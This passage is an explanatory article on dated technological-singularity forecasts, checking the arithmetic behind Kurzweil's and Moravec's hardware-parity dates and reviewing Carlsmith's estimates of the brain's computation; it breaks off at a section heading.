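# The technological singularity as a forecast: when machines might match the human brain

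## What a dated singularity forecast claims

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which machines more capable than people drive technological progress so fast that people can no longer foresee or direct it. Several writers have put dates on it since the 1960s. The best known is 2045, which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil first published in 2005 and reaffirmed in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). Most such dates start from an estimate of how much computing a human brain does. The forecaster works out when a machine will do as much, then infers what will happen next.

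People who quote these dates often conflate three events. Hardware parity is the point at which a computer of a stated price performs as many operations per second as the brain is estimated to perform. Human-level AI is a system, or set of systems, that can do any intellectual task a capable person can. Many writers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for this or for something slightly narrower or broader. The singularity is the runaway change that might follow. A forecaster can be right about one of these events and badly wrong about the next, because a computer as fast as a brain can't match human abilities without suitable software, and a world with human-level AI might keep changing at a pace people can follow.

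### One author, three events

In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) gives separate dates for hardware that matches the brain, the means to recreate human intelligence, and the singularity. He estimates that the brain performs about 10 quadrillion (10^16) calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and a $1,000 machine to reach it by 2020, so his date for hardware parity depends on the machine's price. He expected both the hardware and the software to recreate human intelligence to exist by the end of the 2020s. He calls that "just the precursor" to the singularity, which he dates to 2045.

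Kurzweil usually predicts that machines will match human intelligence in 2029, a date he first gave in 1999. He puts the singularity in 2045, and the sixteen-year gap is a separate forecast. Whether that gap is plausible depends on how the singularity is defined.

### What the word has meant

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and is undefined at zero. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958) contains the earliest known record of anyone applying the word to technology. In this memoir of his late friend, a mathematician and computing pioneer, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as people knew it could not go on.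 Ulam was paraphrasing the conversation rather than quoting von Neumann, and he mentioned neither a date nor thinking machines.

The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from the British statistician I. J. Good, who defined it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good also estimated that simulating all of a person's neurons might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron.

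In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) turned the idea into a claim about the limits of prediction. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, had noticed that novelists who extrapolated carefully kept reaching a future they could not describe. He argued that when greater-than-human intelligence arrives, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He compared this to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but people can simulate a "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would leave people about as far behind as people have left animals. He listed four possible routes to such intelligence: AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the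 human brain. He considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, whichever route produced it, and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress.

Kurzweil's sense of the word is the most favorable to human beings, because they take part in the singularity. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) divides the history of the universe into six epochs and calls the fifth "The Merger of Human Technology with Human Intelligence". Kurzweil has kept the date at 2045, but his description of the event has changed somewhat. In the questions and answers of 2005, the merger comes before the singularity, which begins when technical progress outruns what "unenhanced human intelligence" can follow. By 2024 he was using the word for the merger itself, in which people extend their brains with virtual neurons in the cloud. In 2005 he wrote that the machine intelligence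 created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence of the day. In 2024 he wrote that people would extend their minds many millions-fold by 2045, though the two figures may measure different things.

Annoyed by this mixing of senses, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools: Kurzweil's Accelerating Change, Vinge's Event Horizon, and the Intelligence Explosion, the school he shared with Good. He argued that the three support each other only in their modest versions, not their bold ones. The modest versions claim that advances in technology lead to further advances, that smarter minds would make the future much stranger, and that intelligence can be used to improve intelligence.

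- Bold Accelerating Change holds that technology follows curves smooth enough to date the arrival of AI with fair precision.
- On the bold Event Horizon view nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play at Deep Blue's level.
- The bold Intelligence Explosion works like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress then runs at the speed of transistors and not of neurons.

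Yudkowsky gives an example of a contradictory forecast, in which someone extends Moore's law (the regular shrinking of transistors that has made computing cheaper for decades) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. The Event Horizon school considers that period unpredictable, and the Intelligence Explosion school expects machines to exceed the pace that the forecast assumes.

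Kurzweil dates human-level AI to 2029 and the singularity to 2045, which implies that human-level machines will exist for sixteen years without a singularity. Good and Vinge suggested a shorter gap. Good thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. If the price of computing halves every year, a budget that buys the ordinary machine today buys the ultraintelligent one in twelve months. Vinge, asking what would follow the first machine awakening, talked of "a month or two (or a day or two)". Anyone who accepts 2029 for human-level AI but agrees with Good or Vinge about the pace should find 2045 far too late.

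### Units and rates of growth

Comparing machines with brains takes a few units. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers, so working out 1.5 × 2.2 + 0.7 takes two. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does each second. Imagine a chip that does 10^15 FLOP/s, a million billion every second. Ten thousand such chips running without a break for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, perform

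10^4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

If all that work goes into producing one AI model, the total is the model's training compute. Running compute is the rate at which the finished model performs operations. A model that needs 10^12 FLOP per word and writes 50 words a second has a running compute of 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so one of the imaginary chips could in principle run twenty copies.

Estimates of the brain's computing power are rates, so they can be compared directly with the compute used to run a model, which is also a rate, but not with training compute, which is a total. They therefore can't be used on their own to determine how much computation it takes to produce a capable model. In the older literature, Kurzweil counts "calculations per second", a less precisely defined unit than FLOP/s, and treating the two as equal is an assumption.

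A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in every equal period. Savings of $100 at 7% a year become $107 after one year and $114.49 after two. Their doubling time, which is how long they take to double, is a little over ten years. A quantity with doubling time *d* grows over a period *t* by a factor of 2^(t/d). In 2005, Kurzweil's rule of thumb was a doubling about every year, from which he calculated a factor of a thousand in ten years, a million in twenty and a billion in thirty. His 2024 book gives a doubling time of about sixteen months for the computing that a dollar buys. At that rate, thirty years contain 22.5 doublings, which multiply the quantity by about six million instead of a billion.

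An exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense, because its value is finite at every date, however large it grows. Kurzweil concedes this and calls his use of the word a metaphor.

### The steps behind a date

A singularity forecast based on the brain needs an estimate of the brain's computation, a trend in hardware, an account of how hardware leads to ability, and a feedback loop that turns human-level AI into a runaway. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) addressed the first three in order, asking how much processing the brain does, when hardware will match it, and how people might create the software. On that basis, he made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

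Estimates of the brain's computing power already differed widely in 1992, when the computer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on building a machine that thinks. Vinge reports that most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case those computers might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Vinge took this possibility seriously and wrote that, if it were true, there might never be a singularity, because hardware progress would level off before machines could take over designing hardware.

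The hardware trend supplies the calendar. Vinge rested his own forecast largely on it, calling the curve of the previous decades "amazingly steady".

An estimate of the brain's computing capacity and a hardware trend can give a date for a computer as fast as the brain, but forecasting when machines will match its abilities also requires a route to the software. Both Vinge and Kurzweil knew this. Vinge expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and concluded that self-aware machines would probably arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. Kurzweil devotes one chapter to the brain's computing capacity and another to its software. He proposed reverse-engineering the brain from ever sharper scans, and thought it "conservative" to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

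The feedback loop comes from Good, and Kurzweil also writes of machines that redesign themselves faster and faster. But his date of 2045 seems to depend little on this loop. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his forecast by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, traces the date mostly to further hardware growth and a guess at how much machine computation would upend society.

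A forecast that depends on all four steps is less likely to be right than any one of them. Muehlhauser (2012) declined to tell detailed stories about the future because each step in a story may be probable while the whole story is not. If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of holding, given that the steps before it held, the chance that all four hold is 0.8^4, or about 41%.

### What would make the forecast testable

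Hardly anyone who forecasts the singularity has supplied everything needed to check the forecast later: a named event, a date, a probability, and a measure that the forecaster and the critics accepted beforehand.

In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His forecast had a defined event, a deadline and a probability above one half, but no way to settle borderline cases. The century ended without such a machine. Vinge named calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for thirty years. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. "Surprised" could mean one chance in ten or one in four, which makes the forecast hard to score. He also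 described what failure would look like: hardware curves that begin to flatten in the early 2000s, and machines that grow very powerful without ever waking up.

Of these forecasts, Kurzweil's for 2029 has the best measure. He predicts that a machine will pass a Turing test, in which an AI converses by text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 but did not specify how to run it, so Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor wrote their own, harder rules and bet on the outcome. We cannot tell from the bet how confident either man is. Kurzweil has also made a much larger claim for the same year, which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes: an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". Read literally, that includes nursing and plumbing, so the claim could be false even if a program passes the test in 2029 and Kurzweil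 wins the bet.

The forecast for 2045 is much harder to pin down. It isn't clear how anyone would measure a billionfold rise in intelligence, and whether progress has become too fast to follow depends on who is trying to follow it. The term is loose enough that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, could announce in July 2026 that the singularity was already under way. To use illustrative numbers, a version precise enough to bet on might give a 30% chance that, before 2046, the world economy grows by more than 30% a year for three consecutive years, according to World Bank figures. That would be a fair test of runaway progress, but not of whether anybody had merged with a machine.

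## How a hardware trend is turned into a date

Hardware parity is the only one of the three events that a forecaster can date with a short calculation. The inputs are an estimate of the brain's operations per second, a budget, the speed that budget buys at the start, and the doubling time of price-performance (operations per second per dollar of hardware). Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil built their forecasts on this calculation, though Kurzweil extended it far past the point where a machine equals one brain.

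### The crossing formula

If price-performance doubles at a steady pace, a fixed budget crosses the brain's speed at

date = start year + doubling time × log2(brain's operations per second ÷ operations per second the budget buys at the start).

The log2 term counts doublings. A machine that needs to be eight times faster is three doublings away, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

Suppose a budget buys 10^13 operations per second today and price-performance doubles every two years. If the brain performs 10^15, matching it on the same budget takes a 100-fold improvement, which is 6.6 doublings, or about 13 years. If the brain performs 10^17, it takes a 10,000-fold improvement, which is 13.3 doublings, or about 27 years. Each tenfold error in the brain estimate therefore moves the date by 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years. A budget ten times larger brings the date forward by the same amount.

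Kurzweil (2001) wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that even if estimates of the brain's computing capacity were wrong by orders of magnitude, his dates would shift by "a relatively small number of years". The size of the shift depends on how wrong the estimates are and how fast hardware improves. If hardware performance doubles every year, a thousandfold error moves the date by ten years. The ten-billion-fold gap that pessimists feared at the 1992 workshop is 33 doublings, or 66 years if each takes two.

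An error in the doubling time applies to every doubling, so it shifts the predicted date more the further off it is. In the 27-year example, adding six months to each doubling delays parity by 6.6 years, as much as underestimating the brain's computing power tenfold would.

### Moravec's budget

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, scaled up from the retina to estimate the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions per second. The largest supercomputers could then do a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to pass the brain within a decade. But he did not expect anyone to use them to build a humanlike machine, because he saw no reason to "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human" when real humans were plentiful and cheap. He argued that humanlike machines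 would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, so he set the budget for the machine's "brain" at about $1,000.

Setting the price at $1,000 instead of $20 million delays the forecast date until the hardware's price has fallen 20,000-fold, which requires 14.3 doublings of price-performance. That takes about 14 years if price-performance doubles every year and about 21 years if it doubles every eighteen months.

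Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s, and about every twelve months by the late 1990s. He concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. By his figures, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990, so reaching 100 million MIPS at that price would take 26.6 doublings. Computers would get there in 2017 if capacity doubled every twelve months, in 2030 if it doubled every eighteen months, and in 2043 if it doubled every two years. His forecast therefore required an average pace at least as fast as that of the 1980s, even if the pace of the late 1990s did not last.

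He had been making such forecasts since the 1970s, and Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled how the inputs changed.

| When he made the forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | An Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | In about twenty years |
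| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| *Robot* (late 1990s) | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec seems to misremember his book slightly. *Mind Children* projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030, if the rate of improvement continued.

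Over these 25 years his brain estimate rose a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings, while the budget fell by a factor of a few million, or more than twenty doublings. Most of the shift in his forecast from the 1980s to 2030 therefore came from lowering his estimate of what anybody would pay. Between the two books the brain estimate rose tenfold again, but the date hardly moved because newer data showed computing getting cheaper faster than he had assumed.

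### Why Moravec expected software to follow

Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were already fast enough and the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought the field lacked computing power, and his evidence was a period he called the "big freeze".

According to Moravec, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. More research groups were sharing less funding, so researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990, the power available to individual AI programs doubled roughly every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognize continuous speech and steer vehicles across country. Text-reading programs on 10-MIPS machines had relied on hand-built detectors for the parts of letters, but once computers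 passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

Chess is close to a control group, because computer companies competed for the prestige of winning and lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the freeze. Chess programs improved steadily from 1956 until Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Moravec attributed this improvement to a few good ideas, but mainly to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine.

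This is decent evidence that a shortage of computing power held AI back, but weaker evidence that computing power is enough. Chess programs get better when they search more positions, so they benefit directly from extra speed, but in 1998 nobody had a program for ordinary conversation or scientific research that only needed a faster machine.

Moravec's $1,000 also covers only the computer that runs the finished program. He imagined factories training robot software on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than the robot's own computer, then copying it into every robot. At $1,000 per 10^14 operations per second, such a supercomputer would cost about $1 million. He did not work out how long it would have to run.

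### Kurzweil's 2045, step by step

Kurzweil's date for the singularity comes from a few paragraphs of his 2005 book, which AI Impacts broke down into separate steps. The numerical ones are these:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 of computing will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world will spend about $10^12 a year on computing by 2030, up from more than $10^11 in 2005.
3. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's production will add 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations per second.
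4. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 each also come to 10^26, so one year's new machines will roughly equal all of humanity.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26. The same trillion dollars will then buy 10^35, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil chose 2045 as the date of the singularity because he expected machines to exceed humanity's capacity a billionfold by then, which he considered a "profound expansion of our intelligence". He thought that matching humanity's capacity in the early 2030s would not yet be such an expansion.

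The multiplication is correct, but it requires faster growth than Kurzweil's own rule of thumb of one doubling a year. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 is a billionfold improvement, or 29.9 doublings. To fit them between 2032 and 2045, each doubling can take only 5.2 months, or six months if the growth starts in 2030. At one doubling a year, the final step takes thirty years and ends around 2062.

He also gave a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10^20 for $1,000, which assumes specialized chips and spare capacity borrowed over the internet. From that starting point, a doubling every eight months is enough. But the machines built each year in the early 2030s would then exceed all human brains a thousandfold, which contradicts the claim that the two are roughly equal at that point.

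The spending figure is also uncertain. Kurzweil put spending in 2005 at somewhat over $100 billion a year in the main text, but at about $1 trillion in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). That tenfold difference equals 3.3 doublings, the same as a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects doublings to come faster because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In a 2001 essay, he presented it as a property of any evolutionary process, biological or technological. Each stage produces better tools, which people use to build the next stage, so progress is exponential. As computing becomes more useful, people also spend more on improving it, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises.

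Kurzweil accepted that progress in any single technology follows an S-curve, slow at first, then rapid, then flat, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he counted integrated circuits as the fifth technology to sustain the growth in computing speed per dollar, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that speed per $1,000 doubled every three years before 1950, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and about every year by 2001.

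The mathematical version is short. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and c1 to c4 constants. Kurzweil assumes that V = c1 × W and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, dW/dt = c2 × V. Together these give ordinary exponential growth,

W = W0 × e^(c1 × c2 × t).

He then adds spending that grows exponentially, N = c3 × e^(c4 × t), and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to N × V. The solution is a double exponential,

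W = W0 × exp[(c1 × c2 × c3 ÷ c4) × e^(c4 × t)],

in which the exponent is itself growing exponentially.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. If discoveries instead get harder to make, so that computers a hundred times more powerful add knowledge only ten times as fast, then growth under constant spending is merely quadratic and doubling times get longer. Kurzweil also considered the opposite case, in which returns are so strong that knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, but rejected it because matter and energy appear to be finite. His main argument for the proportional version, which lies between these two, is that it fits the data.

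There is also some independent evidence of acceleration. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay written for the twentieth anniversary of Kurzweil's book, cites estimates by the researchers Martin Hilbert and Priscila López that the world's total computing capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000, and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007. Those figures imply doubling times of about sixteen, thirteen and twelve months. Growth in total capacity did accelerate, but it reflects higher spending as well as cheaper computing, so these figures can't show that price-performance alone sped up that much.

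A different objection, in the LessWrong post *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, is that Kurzweil seems to have picked examples that fit his law of accelerating returns and left out the many technologies that don't. This weakens the general law more than the computing trend, for which he has a century of data. But even for computing, the claim that a new technology always arrives in time to continue the trend rests on four past transitions.

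The more damaging problem is that the law, taken at face value, doesn't produce the growth that the last step needs. In the appendix Kurzweil fitted a curve to the twentieth-century data:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

On this curve the doubling time is about fourteen months in 2005, ten months in 2030 and a little over eight months in 2045, and it doesn't reach six months until about 2072. The curve gives roughly 2.4 × 10^24 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2045, about a fortieth of the 10^26 that Kurzweil used to date the singularity. In his appendix, he puts 10^26 "around the year 2049". The main text's figure is lower than the curve's for the early 2030s and higher for the mid-2040s, so the path between its two figures is steeper than the curve.

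A four-year discrepancy is small in a forecast made forty years ahead, but only if the curve holds. For dates from 2000 onward, Kurzweil's 2001 curve also relies on his assumption that computers would do the arithmetic of neural networks at least a hundred times more cheaply than ordinary calculations, a saving he equated with about six years of progress. This assumption and the shrinking doubling time explain why his $1,000 machine matches a brain in 2023, several years before Moravec's, even though his estimate of the brain's speed was a hundred times higher.

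### Why a billion?

AI Impacts raised two objections to the logic of the final comparison. One was that Kurzweil compares the machines produced in one year with all the brains alive at the time, when he should have compared the brains with all the machines in service. AI Impacts accepted that this makes little difference. If production doubles every year and no machine wears out, the machines in service have at most twice the capacity of the latest year's output, so correcting the mistake brings the date forward by no more than a year.

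The other objection, which is much harder to answer, is that the argument gives no reason why the singularity should arrive when machines exceed human brains a billionfold, rather than when they exceed them a thousandfold or merely equal them. AI Impacts suggested that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, meaning that something disruptive should have happened by then. In that case 2045 would be the latest date for the singularity, but Kurzweil doesn't present it that way.

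The choice of threshold can move the date by decades. The table shows the year in which yearly production of computing capacity would reach each multiple of the capacity of all human brains. It assumes constant spending and starts from Kurzweil's claim that the two will be equal in the early 2030s, taken here as 2032.

| Doubling time | Thousandfold | Millionfold | Billionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
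| 5.2 months | 2036 | 2041 | 2045 |
| 12 months | 2042 | 2052 | 2062 |
| 16 months | 2045 | 2059 | 2072 |

With a very short doubling time, the arbitrary threshold adds only a few years to the forecast. At the slower pace Kurzweil now reports, each extra factor of a thousand adds more than thirteen years. A thousandfold threshold would also give 2045, so the date alone is a poor guide to whether the reasoning behind it was right.

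### The 2024 restatement

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil wrote that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". He reported that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. That is 13.5 doublings in roughly eighteen years, which matches his new doubling time of sixteen months. However, the curve in his 2005 appendix implied growth of about 200,000-fold over the same period, so computing became cheaper quickly but more slowly than he had projected.

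He also cut his estimate of the brain's computing capacity from 10^16 to 10^14 calculations per second. At sixteen months per doubling, this hundredfold cut brings forward the date when machines match the brain by almost nine years, which offsets much of the delay from slower hardware.

The lower brain estimate does not fully offset the hardware shortfall if the old threshold stays. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that, by Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 of computing in 2023 fell two orders of magnitude short of the expected 10^16, which puts it near 10^14. At the lower estimate, ten billion brains come to 10^24, and a trillion dollars of hardware exceeds them a billionfold when $1,000 buys 10^24. Reaching that level from 2023 takes 33 doublings, so the 2005 method with the 2024 inputs gives a date of about 2067.

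Kurzweil has avoided this result by changing what he measures. In his 2024 book, he no longer compares yearly production with all of humanity, and instead ties 2045 to a millions-fold extension of people's own minds. That follows a stage in the 2030s when the nonbiological part of a mind has thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. Growing from thousands to millions takes ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years at sixteen months each. If the earlier stage arrives by about 2032, the later one arrives by 2045 without any acceleration in hardware.

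The cost per person is not absurd either. If $1,000 bought one brain's worth of computing in 2023, it would buy about 93,000 brains' worth in 2045 at the same pace of improvement, and a millionfold extension would cost roughly $11,000. This version requires less computing hardware than the original, but people would also need a brain-computer interface with millions of channels to merge with all that computing. The crossing formula cannot be used to date such an interface, because cheaper chips do not provide one.

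## Estimating how much computation the brain performs

Moravec and Kurzweil used estimates of the brain's computation that ranged from 10^12 to 10^16 operations per second, and both changed their figures over the years. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, reviewed the evidence behind such estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists, and considered four methods: counting the signals between brain cells, scaling up from a piece of the brain that computers can imitate, calculating how much computation the brain's energy supply allows, and comparing communication within the brain to communication within a supercomputer.

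Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform, given the right software. The minimum might be much lower. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by counting the bricks in an old one nearby, which shows how many are enough, although a better design might need far fewer. He also assumed that the computer never has to wait for memory or data, which real machines often do. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he had no room to store the strengths of its connections, which would have taken about 10,000 terabytes, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

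### Counting spikes at synapses

A neuron signals by sending an electrical pulse, or spike, down a fiber that ends in synapses, its junctions with other neurons. When a spike reaches a synapse, it usually releases chemicals that push the next neuron towards firing or away from it. The size of the push is the synapse's weight. Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model this signaling. He concentrates on signals between cells because processes inside a cell can affect a person's performance only by changing the signals it sends to other cells.

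The brain has about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, and Carlsmith assumes that a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. The sum has two steps:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second

10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Neurons fire much less often than most older estimates assumed. In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second and got 2 × 10^16. Bostrom's 1998 estimate of 10^17 used 100 signals per second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for all of them to do so. Lennie (2003), whose work Carlsmith relies on here, calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and estimated the average in the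 cortex at 0.16. Recordings have probably overstated the rate, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. At one spike per second, Kurzweil's 1999 calculation would have given 10^14, which is also the figure he adopted in 2024.

The number of FLOP per spike is harder to estimate. In the simplest model, a spike takes one addition, which adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. But a real synapse's effect rises and fades over several milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar (2010) allows 40 FLOP to reproduce that. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers this and leaves some room for other complications.

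A model must also calculate when each neuron fires. A simplified neuron model by Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per neuron for each millisecond of simulated time, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the electrical currents in a neuron, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin-Huxley model more detailed than necessary. Synapses are at least a thousand times more numerous than neurons, but modeling the neurons takes about as much computation as modeling the synapses because the program updates every neuron many times a second and a synapse only when a spike arrives.

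If the program also had to update every synapse once a millisecond, it would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Some brain simulations do work that way, and omitting these updates is the first reason Carlsmith lists for why his range could be too low.

An estimate should also include the computation needed for learning, which changes the synapses. Several of Carlsmith's experts compared learning to the standard training method for artificial neural networks, in which a backward pass through the network takes about as much computation as the forward pass. If that comparison holds, learning multiplies the total by a small factor. But nobody knows how the brain learns, and it needs much less data than AI systems do.

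Brains also pass signals through diffusing chemicals, direct electrical junctions between cells, local electric fields and perhaps blood flow. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons and seem to take some part in signaling, but each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Carlsmith expects all these mechanisms together to add little to the brain's total computation, because most are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes. He admits that he is largely deferring to neuroscientists, who tend to treat them as secondary.

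The range could also be far too high, just as a naive estimate of a computer chip's capacity would be. The V100, a graphics chip used for AI, has 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate its capacity at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times its real capacity of about 10^14 FLOP/s. There is some evidence that the same could happen with the brain, since about ten independent variables can often describe the activity of thousands of neighboring neurons. A program that could track those variables directly wouldn't need to model every neuron.

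### How complicated is one neuron?

Most of a neuron's inputs arrive on its dendrites. Besides passing these inputs along to be added up, dendrites combine some of them in nonlinear ways and produce spikes of their own. Kurzweil allowed for this in 2005 by assuming 1,000 calculations for every spike through a synapse, which gave an upper bound of 10^19 calculations per second for simulating a particular person's mind.

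Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), whose experiment Carlsmith examines at length, tried to measure the complexity directly. They started with a detailed computer simulation of one pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. They fed it random inputs and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. Accurate predictions required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

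The seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps for each millisecond of the cell's activity. Each step counts as two FLOP, so imitating one neuron takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that makes 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 20,000 times the top of the mechanistic range.

This is a reason to worry that the simpler estimates leave something out, but it falls well short of showing that the brain needs 10^21 FLOP/s. Beniaguev and colleagues called the network's size an upper bound and thought a much smaller one might do the same job. They also required predictions that may be more precise than the brain needs. The network imitated a simulation, and neuroscientists don't know how closely such simulations match living cells. In 2020 the work was also unpublished, and Carlsmith knew of no other result like it.

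Simulating a system can also take more computation than the system itself can perform. Predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, for example, but a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing what neurons can do by teaching a living pyramidal cell a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as classifying handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons compute a great deal. The computer scientist Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, told Carlsmith that he was very skeptical that a neuron could do it.

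Dario Amodei, another adviser at the time and now the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a reason to expect much less computation. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP and a nonlinear step at the end takes perhaps 10 more, which makes 1,010. If the inputs are divided among ten dendritic branches, each branch adds 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear step, for 110 FLOP. The cell body then adds the ten results and applies a final nonlinear step, for another 20. The total is 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more. Since a tree can't have more branching points than inputs, dendrites could increase the computation at most about elevenfold.

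The argument works only if the program already processes every input at every time step. In the mechanistic estimate, it processes only spikes. A neuron with 1,000 inputs that each carry one spike a second receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP to process. If the program also has to recompute 100 dendritic branches every millisecond, the computation required could rise a hundredfold or more. Carlsmith himself notes this, and considers dendrites probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation it takes to determine when neurons fire.

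Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, had reached a similarly high figure in 2015. Carlsmith reports his estimate as 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s and attributes it to the computations that dendrites and other parts of the neuron might perform. Dettmers concluded that a singularity this century was unlikely. His figure is close to the one that follows from the pyramidal cell, but this is weak confirmation, since both estimates treat a single neuron as comparable to a multi-layer network and both would be wrong if it is simpler than that. His estimate is also given to four significant digits, though none of the biological inputs is known that precisely.

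### How much biology to include

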